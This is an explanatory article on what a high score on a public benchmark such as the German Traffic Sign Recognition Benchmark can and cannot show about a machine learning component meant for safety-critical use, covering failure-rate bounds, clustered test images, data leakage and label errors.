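# Validating a safety-oriented machine learning prototype on a public benchmark before safety-critical deployment

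## What is being validated, and why on a public benchmark?

A public benchmark is a published dataset with a fixed test set and metric, which researchers use to compare methods. Many machine learning components meant for cars, hospitals or factories get their first serious test on one. Developers train a model on the published examples, run it on the test set, report the score and often describe the component as validated. How far that description is justified depends first on what the component is for.

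The systems at issue are safety-critical, meaning that their failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. Examples include anti-lock brakes, ventilators, train protection and reactor shutdown systems. In this field, safety mainly means protection from physical harm. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adopts this meaning and excludes the wider public debate about "AI safety", which includes concerns over privacy, fairness and inequality. It also excludes purely software systems such as chatbots, though it acknowledges that their failure or misuse can cause harm.

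Safety is a matter of degree. Engineers estimate how often a harm will occur and how severe it will be, and combine the two into a risk. Under the definition the National Academies adopt, a system is safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates in that setting. The tolerable risk for the same aircraft may differ between military and passenger service. Safety and risk are properties of the whole system, and so are hazards, which are system states that can lead to harm, such as a car not slowing for a stop sign. Engineers then derive safety requirements from each hazard. These are testable conditions that the components must meet.

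### Components that act and components that guard

Here, a prototype is a learned component that was built to show that a method works but is not yet part of a product. Some prototypes perform a safety-relevant task themselves. For example, a pedestrian detector marks the people in a camera image so that the car can brake for them, and a sepsis alarm checks a patient's records for signs of a dangerous reaction to infection and alerts the staff.

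Other prototypes are safeguards, which monitor another model and reject, flag or override its outputs. A safeguard that works while the system is running is called a runtime monitor. One example is SafeML, which measures the statistical distance between the data arriving in operation and the training data. If the distance is too great, the system can treat the model's output as unreliable and ask a human operator instead. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) set out to make SafeML easier to configure.

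A detector fails when it misses a pedestrian, while a monitor fails when it raises no alarm after such a miss, or raises alarms so often that people switch it off. A monitor's score therefore depends on the model it monitors and the mistakes that model makes.

### Two meanings of "validation"

Developers of both kinds divide their data in much the same way. On the training set, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the known answers. Developers make other choices, such as how many layers a neural network should have or when training should stop, by trying several versions on a second portion of the data and keeping the best. The best version's score on that portion tends to overstate its performance, because it may have won partly by luck on those examples. Developers therefore keep a third portion, the test set, out of both training and tuning, and report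 the model's score on it.

Machine learning researchers usually call the second portion, which is used for tuning, the validation set. The European Union's AI Act has made this usage law. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines validation data as data for evaluating a trained system and tuning it, and testing data as data for an independent evaluation that confirms the expected performance.

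Safety engineers use the word "validation" much more broadly, to mean confirming that the built system meets its safety requirements in its intended use. It comes late in a project, after the team has analysed the hazards, written the requirements, designed the parts and put them together. WCG, a clinical research company, quotes a similar definition from US medical device regulation: objective evidence that the requirements "for a specific intended use can be consistently fulfilled".

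The two usages conflict when a machine learning team applies to a regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addressed the problem in its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that the agency acknowledges the AI community's use of "validation" for curating data and tuning models, but does not want that usage in applications. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2025), singled out the agency's warning to use the word only as the device regulations define it. The caution is reasonable, because "We validated the model on 10,000 images" could mean that a team used those images to choose the model's settings or that it has shown the device to be fit for its purpose, and a reader who guesses wrong will badly misjudge the evidence.

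A benchmark run tests a component. It is not validation in the machine learning sense, because its test set should have played no part in tuning, or in the engineering sense, because it involves no vehicle, no driver or patient, and no stated intended use.

### The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark

Traffic sign recognition is a compact example of such a test. Researchers at the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum and the University of Copenhagen built the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) for a competition at a neural network conference in 2011. Each picture shows one sign, and the task is to name its type.

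The pictures come from about ten hours of daytime video, which the team recorded from a car on different types of road in Germany in March, October and November 2010. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes how the team turned the video into a dataset. The camera filmed each sign repeatedly as the car approached, and the paper calls the resulting sequence of images a track. Tracks ran from about 5 to 250 images, depending on the car's speed, and the images from a slow approach were nearly identical. The team began with 144,769 labelled images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes. It discarded every track with fewer than 30 images, then every class with fewer than nine tracks, and took 30 evenly spaced images from each remaining track. That left 51,840 images in 43 classes, from a little over 1,700 physical signs. These rules removed 27 classes and some 700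 signs, among them the rarer types and the signs that the camera caught only briefly.

Half of the images went into the basic training set, a quarter into the "validation set" and a quarter into the final test set. All 30 images of any one sign went into the same set, so that no model would be tested on a sign that was in its training data. The final test set has 12,630 images, which at 30 images per sign is 421 physical signs.

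Every GTSRB image is cropped to one sign with a narrow margin around it, and sizes range from 15 by 15 pixels to 222 by 193. A classifier tested on GTSRB therefore never has to find a sign in a street scene or recognize that there is none. In a car, some other component must do both. Stallkamp and colleagues review an older system for 48 types of sign that got 85.3% right when it had to find the signs as well as classify them, although its classification errors alone were below 9%. In 2013, the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum introduced a separate benchmark for finding signs, *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, which has 900 full camera images, each with zero to six signs.

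The competition ran in two stages. In January 2011 the organisers put a first test set online for three days and showed each team its score immediately. *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2011) reports that a few participants submitted many entries that seemed to differ only in small adjustments. Those teams were in effect tuning on the test set, and the organisers had to impose a limit of ten submissions. The best score in that round was 98.98%. Afterwards the organisers released the answers and added the images to the training data under the name "validation set". The same images have thus been both a test set and a tuning set, which shows how easily even careful people can use the two terms inconsistently.

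The second stage took place at the conference on 2 August 2011, with images that only the organisers had seen. Each team could submit once and had about 80 minutes to run its classifier, as the organisers announced on the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* page. The metric was the share of images classified correctly, and every mistake counted equally. The table gives the main scores from the 2012 paper and the approximate number of misclassified images each implies.

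| Classifier | Correct | Images wrong, of 12,630 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee of convolutional neural networks | 99.46% | 68 |
| Best individual person | 99.22% | 99 |
| Average over 32 people | 98.84% | 147 |
| Single multi-scale convolutional network | 98.31% | 213 |
| Random forest (a vote among 500 decision trees) | 96.14% | 488 |
| Linear discriminant analysis (a simple linear classifier) | 95.68% | 546 |

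The winning committee combined several convolutional neural networks, which learn their own visual features from the pixels, and it beat the best human by a statistically significant margin. The 32 people each saw 400 random cut-outs on a screen and clicked a button for the class. The "best individual" was the top performer of eight candidates in a trial on 500 images, and then classified the whole test set in several sittings. Stallkamp and colleagues note that the set-up was unfamiliar to the participants and did not reflect real traffic, where a driver sees the sign grow larger and knows what kind of road it stands on. The result therefore compares people and machines at naming small, often blurred pictures, not at driving.

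Scores have risen slightly since. The Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB results* page lists an entry at 99.71%, and Farhad and colleagues reached about 99.73% with what they call a simple convolutional network. Methods that score above 99% on this dataset are no longer unusual.

### Why researchers start here

Benchmarks are not the real world, but sign recognition systems were harder to compare before GTSRB. Stallkamp and colleagues reviewed earlier publications and found results of 97% correct on 1,300 images from six classes, 94% on 23 classes with a test set of 1,700, up to 95% on 98 British images, and 95.5% on some 36,000 Spanish images of 193 classes. Readers could not rank these systems because each group had used its own data, most of it unavailable to others. For the Spanish study, it was also unclear whether pictures of the same physical sign had ended up in both training and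 test sets. A common test set makes scores such as 98.31% and 99.46% comparable and lets a sceptical reader repeat the experiment.

Another reason to use a public benchmark is that few university groups could equip a car, record ten hours of driving and label well over 100,000 images just to test an idea. The data on the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB dataset* page are free to use, and the organisers supplied ready-made image features so that people without a background in image processing could take part. More than 20 teams entered the first stage.

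Testing on recorded images also puts nobody at risk if the classifier misreads a sign. Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, in *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, point to several accidents on American roads in which the unexpected failure of an autonomous vehicle led to severe property damage and casualties. Trying an untested classifier in traffic would be hard to defend when a harmless first check was available.

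Benchmark testing can expose both unsuitable methods and specific weaknesses in stronger ones. In the first stage of the competition, a nearest-neighbour method, which gives each new image the label of the most similar training images, got only about 73% right, while a simple linear classifier using the same kind of features reached 96.32%. That result was reason enough to rule out the nearest-neighbour method for use in a car. The random forest in the final stage scored 96.14% overall but only 87.50% on the signs that end a restriction. More than 15% of the winning committee's errors came from a single right-of-way sign, which was so overexposed in half of its images that the yellow centre had mostly vanished. An engineer could respond to that finding by checking how the camera sets its exposure.

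A method that cannot classify clean, cropped images of German traffic signs is unlikely to do better in a moving car, so a poor benchmark score is a good reason to stop. A high score, however, is a much weaker reason to proceed.

### From a score to a claim about safety

Published abstracts tend to mention benchmark scores and practical use close together, leaving readers to infer that a good score makes a component fit for use. They seldom say so outright. The abstract of the 2011 GTSRB paper introduces the competition, then mentions driver assistance systems, for which automatic sign recognition "is required", and then describes a "comprehensive, lifelike dataset". The abstract of the 2012 paper ends with the finding that the networks "outperformed the human test persons". Each statement is defensible on its own, but together they suggest that a machine reads road signs better than drivers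 do, which Stallkamp and colleagues did not measure.

For safeguards, the step from a safety concern to a public benchmark can be even shorter. The abstract by Farhad and colleagues starts from the need to ensure "reliability or even safety" and offers a practical approach, demonstrated on "a well known traffic sign recognition problem" and in a driving simulator. In the body, they call GTSRB "a good representation of safety-critical application of ML-components", which treats the dataset as a stand-in for the road. They are more careful elsewhere, writing that methods like theirs will hardly be a "silver bullet" and that a safety argument has to be specific to an application and its context.

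Suppose a team has a classifier with 99.46% accuracy on GTSRB and wants to rely on it in a car that must slow for stop signs. The score has to be free of label errors and not inflated by using the test set during development. It has to be based on enough separate physical signs to support a failure rate as low as the car needs, and accuracy in the high nineties is far short of what safety engineers require. It also has to reflect the mistakes that matter for safety, since reading a stop sign as a speed limit can be more dangerous than confusing two warning signs. The performance has to carry over to the operating domain, which is the roads, weather, light and cameras with which the car will work. Finally, the rest of the car has to find the sign for the classifier and brake in time once the classifier has identified it.

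## How low a failure rate can a test set demonstrate?

The size of a benchmark limits how low a failure rate it can demonstrate, even if the benchmark is otherwise flawless. Suppose that every GTSRB label is correct, that no test image influenced the development of the classifier, and that the images are a fair sample of the signs a car will meet. A classifier that gets all 12,630 images right might never err. It might also err once in 50,000 images, since a classifier with that failure rate would still get a perfect score on almost four out of five test sets of this size. Nobody could tell which from the score alone, but a perfect score does rule out failure rates so high that they would almost certainly have produced an error.

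### The bound when nothing fails

Let p be the probability that the classifier gets a randomly chosen image wrong, and n the number of images in the test. If the images are independent trials, the chance of getting all of them right is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to look for the value of p at which a perfect result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result. For 12,630 images without an error, it is about 2.4 in 10,000. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would produce at least one error at least 95% of the time. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

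The same formula gives the test set size needed to demonstrate a target failure rate. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a test set that allows for one failure must be more than 50% larger.

| Failure rate to demonstrate, at 95% confidence | Independent trials needed if none fails | If one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
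| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

GTSRB's test set falls between the second and third rows. The last row calls for nearly 240,000 test sets of its size.

These are minimum sizes, and a classifier whose true failure rate only just meets the target will probably fail such a test, because it has a 5% chance of completing it without errors. To pass nine times out of ten, a classifier needs a true failure rate about 28 times lower than the one the team wants to demonstrate.

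### When the classifier makes errors

Real classifiers do make errors on GTSRB, and for them the standard tool is the exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval after the two statisticians who devised it. Its upper end is the failure rate at which so few errors, or fewer, would have had a 2.5% chance. Its lower end is the rate at which so many errors, or more, would have had a 2.5% chance. Between them lie the rates that the result does not rule out at 95% confidence. (With 2.5% at each end, the upper limit for zero errors is 3.7/n. The 3/n bound puts the whole 5% on one side.)

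A score of 99.5% on GTSRB means 63 errors in 12,630 images, which gives an interval of about 0.38% to 0.64% for the error rate. The competition's winning committee of networks made 68 errors, for an interval of 0.42% to 0.68%. Farhad and colleagues reached an accuracy of around 99.73%, which on the full test set would mean 34 errors and an interval of 0.19% to 0.38%. With this many errors, the test set is large enough to estimate the rate fairly precisely, provided that the images are independent trials.

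### Thirty images of one sign

The test images are not independent. They show only 421 physical signs, and the 30 images of each sign tend to be misclassified together because they share the same graffiti, shadow and low sun. This dependence is why Stallkamp and colleagues never split a sign's images between the training and test sets, and it is just as strong within the test set.

Survey statisticians handle clustered data of this kind with the design effect. If each cluster has m members and r is the correlation between two members of the same cluster, the design effect is

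1 + (m − 1) × r

and the data are worth n divided by that number of independent trials. Here r is the probability that two images of one sign both fail, minus p², all divided by p(1 − p). It is 0 when the images fail independently and 1 when all 30 images of a sign always succeed or fail together. The table applies the formula to GTSRB.

| Correlation r | Design effect | Images are worth | Bound after zero errors |
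|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12,630 trials | 0.024% |
| 0.05 | 2.45 | 5,155 trials | 0.058% |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 3,238 trials | 0.093% |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 815 trials | 0.37% |
| 1 | 30 | 421 trials | 0.71% |

At r = 0.5 the bound is 15 times higher than the simple calculation suggested. This value of r is only an assumption, but the published results allow a rough check. The overexposed right-of-way sign accounts for at least 11 of the winning committee's 68 errors. If images failed independently, the probability of that many errors on any one sign would be less than one in a trillion. Even if the other 57 errors had all fallen on different signs, that one sign would put r at about 0.05. The true value for the committee is probably higher, since blur and graffiti also affect several images of a sign, but calculating it would require a count of errors per sign. For a classifier that makes no errors,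 r cannot be estimated from the results, so the cautious course is to count signs rather than images and report a bound of 0.71%.

Dependence also widens the interval around an observed error rate. With r = 0.5, the committee's 68 errors in 12,630 images carry about as much information as 4 or 5 errors in 815, and the interval grows from 0.42–0.68% to roughly 0.16–1.3%.

The committee's lead over the best human also looks less certain. Stallkamp and colleagues compared the two with McNemar's test, which uses only the images on which the committee and the human disagree, and found a p-value of 0.014. The test assumes the images are independent. If the disagreements cluster by sign, even as mildly as r = 0.05, the p-value rises to about 0.12, and the lead is no longer statistically significant by the usual standard.

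Even 421 may overstate the number of independent examples. The signs come from about ten hours of video, so signs that the car passed on the same afternoon share the light and the weather. Signs filmed together are weaker evidence than signs filmed separately, even for the conditions the videos cover.

### Stop signs alone

Validating a car that must slow for stop signs requires a failure rate for stop signs, which an average over 43 classes cannot provide. Stallkamp and colleagues chart the size of each class but don't print the counts, so we use the average class instead, which has 294 test images of about ten physical signs.

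If a classifier gets all 294 images right and the images are treated as independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. With r = 0.5, the images are equivalent to 19 independent trials and the bound is about 15%. If each of the ten signs counts as only one trial, the 3/n approximation is too crude, and solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.05 gives a bound of 26%. A perfect score on the benchmark's stop signs is thus compatible with a classifier that misreads one stop sign in four. The rarest classes have nine signs in the whole dataset and about two in the test set, for which the bound is 78%.

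The expectation that a modern network will misread fewer than a quarter of all stop signs comes from how such networks perform elsewhere, not from the ten signs. To demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from the test alone, a team would need about 3,000 different stop signs. The GTSRB recordings yielded about 40 signs per class in ten hours, so at that pace the team would have to film for about 750 hours.

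### 97% and one in a billion

The National Academies write that today's best computer vision algorithm classifies 97.0% of images correctly on ImageNet, a large benchmark of everyday objects, whereas a common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. They conclude that existing machine learning methods alone cannot raise accuracy from 97.0% to 99.9999999%.

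The conclusion is right, but the comparison has two faults. The first concerns the 97.0%, which the National Academies cite from *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019). It is the top-5 accuracy of the paper's largest network, which means the right label is among the network's five best guesses 97.0% of the time. The network's first guess is right 84.3% of the time. A car cannot act on five guesses about a sign, so the relevant error rate is 15.7%. The 97.0% figure was also six years old when the National Academies called it today's best.

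The second fault is harder to fix, because the 10⁻⁹ has no unit. ImageNet accuracy is a rate per image, whereas targets of 10⁻⁹ usually apply per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, trace the most quoted target to civil airliners, which must have fewer than 10⁻⁹ "catastrophic failure conditions" per hour, excluding software faults. This is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. For a system that acts only in an emergency, such as a reactor shutdown system, engineers instead set a probability of failure per demand. For the protection system of a proposed British reactor, that figure was also 10⁻⁹.

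The failure rate allowed per input can be far lower than the rate allowed per mission. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the example of a flight computer whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. It processes 10 inputs a second, or 360,000 in ten hours, so if any wrong output counts as a failure, the allowed rate is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. A tester who took 10⁻⁹ as the allowed rate per input would accept a rate 360,000 times too high.

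A similar conversion works for traffic signs. Stallkamp and colleagues labelled 2,416 signs in about ten hours of driving, or roughly 240 an hour. On such roads, the bound of 0.71% per sign after a perfect GTSRB score corresponds to 1.7 misread signs per hour. A target of 10⁻⁹ misreadings per hour would be about 4 × 10⁻¹² per sign, more than nine orders of magnitude below that bound. No car maker would set that target for a sign classifier, because most misread signs harm nobody and the car has other protections.

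### The classic results on very low failure rates

Safety engineers faced this problem in aircraft and reactor software long before neural networks. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, calculated how long a life test would take for a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission. Such a system has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours, so a single copy would run for 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. A usable estimate requires more than one failure, so the test would have to run even longer.

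Butler and Finelli found that testing faster than real time helps only when the system receives few inputs in service. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day in service could reach the target after 1.3 years of testing, whereas a flight control system with ten inputs a second would still need over a million years. A sign classifier can work through a stored dataset far more quickly than a car can drive past the signs, but faster processing doesn't give the team the new, correctly labelled signs it needs. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier paper and observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the doubt had shifted to whether the simulator and the program that judges the answers were trustworthy.

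Repairing each failure and extrapolating the improvement does not remove the need for impractically long tests. In data that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to under 0.001 as testers removed six bugs. On that trend, the program would meet the flight target after 23 bugs were removed. But each remaining bug causes failures less often than the last, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, so the repaired program needs its own long run without failures. This risk is greater for a neural network, because retraining it on a few misread signs can change its response to every other sign.

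Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar limit using Bayesian inference instead of a confidence bound. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which states what the assessor believes before the test, and updates it with the results. They showed that, for an assessor with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and an assessor who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion. If the GTSRB images were independent, a perfect score would justify only about even odds that the next 12,630 answers would all be correct.

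The best-known version of the argument concerns self-driving cars. In a 2016 report for RAND, a US research organisation, Kalra and Paddock started from the death rate for human drivers. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the report, states that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. This is the 3/n bound with miles in place of images, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need twelve and a half years. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Injuries are far more frequent, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would demonstrate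 the human injury rate.

Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes even more driving. RAND's figure for a 20% improvement in the fatality rate was 5 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) disputes that figure and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo because they all rest on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. It proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection is sound, but it doesn't apply to the figure of 275 million miles, because that figure comes from the binomial distribution, as the 3/n bound does.

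In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini said that these papers set no numerical limit on what testing can support, although people sometimes cite them as proof that it can never support a claim below one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had argued that each claim, at each level of confidence, requires a certain amount of failure-free operation, which may or may not be feasible for a given project. Testing whether a sign classifier is right on 999 signs in 1,000 takes a lot of work but is well within reach. The 12,630 images of GTSRB are not enough to support that claim, because they show only 421 different signs.

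### Reaching a low rate with several components

The National Academies want engineers to design systems that meet the 10⁻⁹ target even though their learned components cannot, for instance by adding radar or laser sensors for cases in which the camera fails. In principle, this also makes testing easier. If two components each fail once in 1,000 signs, and fail independently, both will fail on the same sign once in a million. A team can demonstrate the 1 in 1,000 rate for each component with 3,000 trials.

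This calculation holds only if the components fail independently. Butler and Finelli, and later Littlewood and Strigini, examined software in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the system takes a vote. Both pairs concluded that engineers cannot assume the versions fail independently. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every version. When one version fails, the input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to fail too. The same applies to two networks processing images of the same overexposed sign. If the second component fails in only one in ten of the cases where the first does, the joint failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if the failures were independent. To measure the joint rate directly, the team must test the whole system, and demonstrating a rate of one in a million again takes 3 million trials.

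### What prior evidence can save

All these calculations treat the test as the only evidence. Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) object that the mileage studies leave this knowledge out. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which lets an assessor include prior knowledge without having to invent a complete prior.

In its simplest form, the assessor makes one statement: with probability θ, the failure rate is no higher than some very low value ε. Many different priors fit that statement. The method picks the least favourable of them for the claim that the rate is below a required bound b. In that worst case, the rate is either exactly ε, with probability θ, or just above b, with probability 1 − θ. After n trials without failure, the odds that the requirement holds are then at least

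θ/(1 − θ) × ((1 − ε)/(1 − b))^n

In this example, b is the human fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and ε is a hundredth of that. An assessor who is 90% sure before any test driving that the car's failure rate is no higher than ε needs about 69 million failure-free miles to be 95% sure that it meets the requirement. That is a quarter of the 275 million needed with no prior. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 273 million, and one who starts at 10% needs about 476 million. The method can therefore save a great deal of driving, but only for an assessor who already had good grounds for confidence.

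It can also show how much a benchmark adds to prior confidence. Suppose the sign classifier must fail on at most one in 1,000 signs, and the team is 90% sure before testing that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000. A perfect result on GTSRB's 421 test signs would raise the team's confidence that the classifier meets the requirement from 90% to 93%.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that a strong prior needs a scientific foundation, and they examined several possible ones. Engineers in other fields trust a new design when it changes little from a proven one, when it is simple, or when it is much stronger than its normal load requires. None of these reasons carries over easily to complex software, which has no clear equivalent of load. A good development process is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a company's method has produced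 n successful products out of n, and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten justify about 92%, and only if the new product resembles the old ones and the old ones were shown to meet the same target.

Mathematical proof is the last possible source of prior evidence, and it is the weakest for learned components. The National Academies report that methods for proving properties of neural networks cover only narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing. This is a problem for a sign classifier because the prior evidence should come from something other than the test, and for a neural network there is little else. Earlier benchmark results can contribute if the team does not count the same images twice, but they are also tests, so the same 3/n limit applies to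 them. Zhao and colleagues say that prior evidence can reduce the testing a vehicle needs if the vehicle's design "allows strong expectations of safety before road testing". For a car that reads signs with a neural network, such expectations would have to come mainly from the parts around the network, such as a conventional speed limiter simple enough for engineers to analyse in full.

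## What can make the score itself wrong?

Those calculations are valid only if every label was correct and the test images were not used in development. If either condition fails, the score is wrong even for the benchmark's own images, and no confidence bound computed from it can be trusted.

### The same sign on both sides of the split

Leakage means that information from the test set, or information that won't be available in use, reaches the model during development. On image benchmarks it often happens when the team divides the data. Suppose a team pools all 51,840 GTSRB images and draws a quarter of them at random for testing. For each test image, the dataset has 29 others of the same physical sign, and about 22 of them will end up in the training set. The classifier is then nearly always tested on signs it has already seen, with the same graffiti and the same tree behind the pole, so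 a method that memorises pictures would do almost as well as one that has learned what a stop sign looks like.

The official GTSRB split keeps whole tracks together, but the problem can return when developers split a tuning set from the published training images. The training file names contain the track number, so a few lines of code can keep each track together. A default random split ignores those numbers and can put images from the same track in both sets. The tuning score then stays high even when the network has begun to memorise, and the team may choose an overfitted version. The official test score is still accurate for that version, but the team could have had a better model.

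The remedy is group-wise splitting, which assigns all the data from one source to the same side of the split. *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition* (2019) introduces a dataset of 13,239 sign instances in 200 categories, with all images of one physical sign kept on the same side. A much larger dataset, from *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026), includes some 293,000 artificially altered copies of its images, and each copy stays on the same side as its original. For tests on a particular region, the developers also remove that region's images from the training data.

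The data should be split by whatever will be new when the system is in use, which for a medical model is usually the patient. One public collection of chest X-rays has 112,120 images of 30,805 people, so a random split of the images puts many patients in both the training and test sets, and a network can score well partly by recognising patients it saw in training. If the model will go to hospitals that supplied no training data, the team should split by hospital, since each one has its own machines and practices.

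In driving data, the group may be a place. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two datasets used to test how well a car can map the road around it. The recording cars had often revisited the same streets, so the test sets contained places from the training sets. When the researchers split the data by location instead, performance fell significantly, and some earlier conclusions about which design worked better became doubtful.

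### How common leakage is

Leakage can also occur without duplicate images. A team may fill in missing values or choose which measurements to use before splitting the data into training and test sets. A model may also use an input that reveals the answer. A sepsis alarm that uses antibiotic orders would score well because doctors order antibiotics once they suspect sepsis, but by then the alarm is of little use.

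Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews that had found leakage in published research and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, drawn from 41 reviews and critiques. Eleven of the 41 found training and test data that were not independent, the fault that splitting a track would cause.

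Twenty of the 41 reviews give both the number of papers examined and the number with faults. Together, these 20 found faults in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. The share ranged from 18 of 122 papers in one review of neuroimaging to every paper in two small reviews, one of satellite imaging and one of research on family relations. Reviewers probably look hardest where they expect trouble, so 55% is not an estimate for machine learning research as a whole. The total of 648 is almost certainly too low. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan call it a likely "vast underestimate" because many fields have never been searched systematically.

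They also re-ran some of the studies. Of 12 papers on predicting civil wars, four had leakage, and all four had reported that complex models beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. With the errors corrected, the complex models did not do substantially better. According to Princeton University's account, none of the errors could be found by reading the papers without going through the code.

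### Wrong labels

A benchmark score measures how often a model agrees with the labels, and some labels are wrong. Let e be the share of wrong labels and t the model's true error rate. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the labellers' mistakes, and the two seldom pick the same wrong class, the measured error rate is roughly

e + t

Suppose 63 of GTSRB's test labels, or 0.5%, were wrong. A perfect classifier would then score 99.50%, and one that truly errs once in 10,000 images would score 99.49%, a difference of about one image. To tell them apart, the team would have to know the label error rate, e, almost exactly. If it relabels 1,000 randomly chosen images and finds five wrong labels, the 95% interval for e runs from 0.16% to 1.2%. A measured classifier error rate of 0.54% is then compatible with a true rate anywhere between zero and about 0.4%.

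A benchmark can't measure a true error rate well below its label error rate until someone corrects the labels. A larger test set doesn't help if the same process labels it, because the proportion of wrong labels stays about the same. Label errors can also inflate a model's score. If the labellers confused the same two signs in the training and test data, a network that learned their mistake would be marked correct for repeating it.

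The Institut für Neuroinformatik calls GTSRB's labels reliable on its dataset page because the annotation was semi-automatic. The only correction it lists there was to image widths and heights that were off by a pixel, not to class labels. Still, even a few wrong labels would matter at today's scores. Mislabeling one whole track would affect 30 test images, or 0.24% of the set, and Farhad and colleagues' network had an error rate of only about 0.27%.

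In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues drew wide attention to label errors by finding them in the test sets of ten widely used datasets. Later audits have mostly dealt with tests for language models, and the largest recent correction was to FrontierMath, a set of very hard original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI that expert mathematicians write and review. Epoch AI first estimated, from second reviews of a random subsample, that about 1 in 20 problems had errors. In May 2026 it announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. Epoch AI released the corrected version in June, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that 42% of the problems had errors. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

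Naming a road sign is far easier than writing a correct answer to a research-level mathematics problem, so there is no reason to expect 42% of GTSRB's labels to be wrong. The early estimate of a 1 in 20 error rate is the more useful warning for other fields. Qualified reviewers checked a random sample, but their estimate was still too low by a factor of about eight, because reviewers can count only the errors they notice.

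### Using models to find wrong labels

An easy way to search for bad labels is to run several models and check the items on which they all disagree with the answer key. Yue and Vance did this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 questions to 12 models. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, and it differed from the key. The key was wrong for 63 of these questions, and the other six remained unresolved.

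So when all 12 models' answers differed from the key, the key was usually wrong. But an earlier expert review had already corrected 85 keys among these questions, and only 34 of the original keys differed from all 12 models' answers. The method would have missed the other 51, or 60%.

Agreement between models is also weaker evidence of a wrong label than the number of agreeing models suggests. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined MMStar, a test of 1,500 questions about images, and found 134 on which every usable model answer contradicted the label. The paper rightly treats these as candidates for human review, because models often make the same mistakes. When two of its three models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% if their errors had been unrelated.

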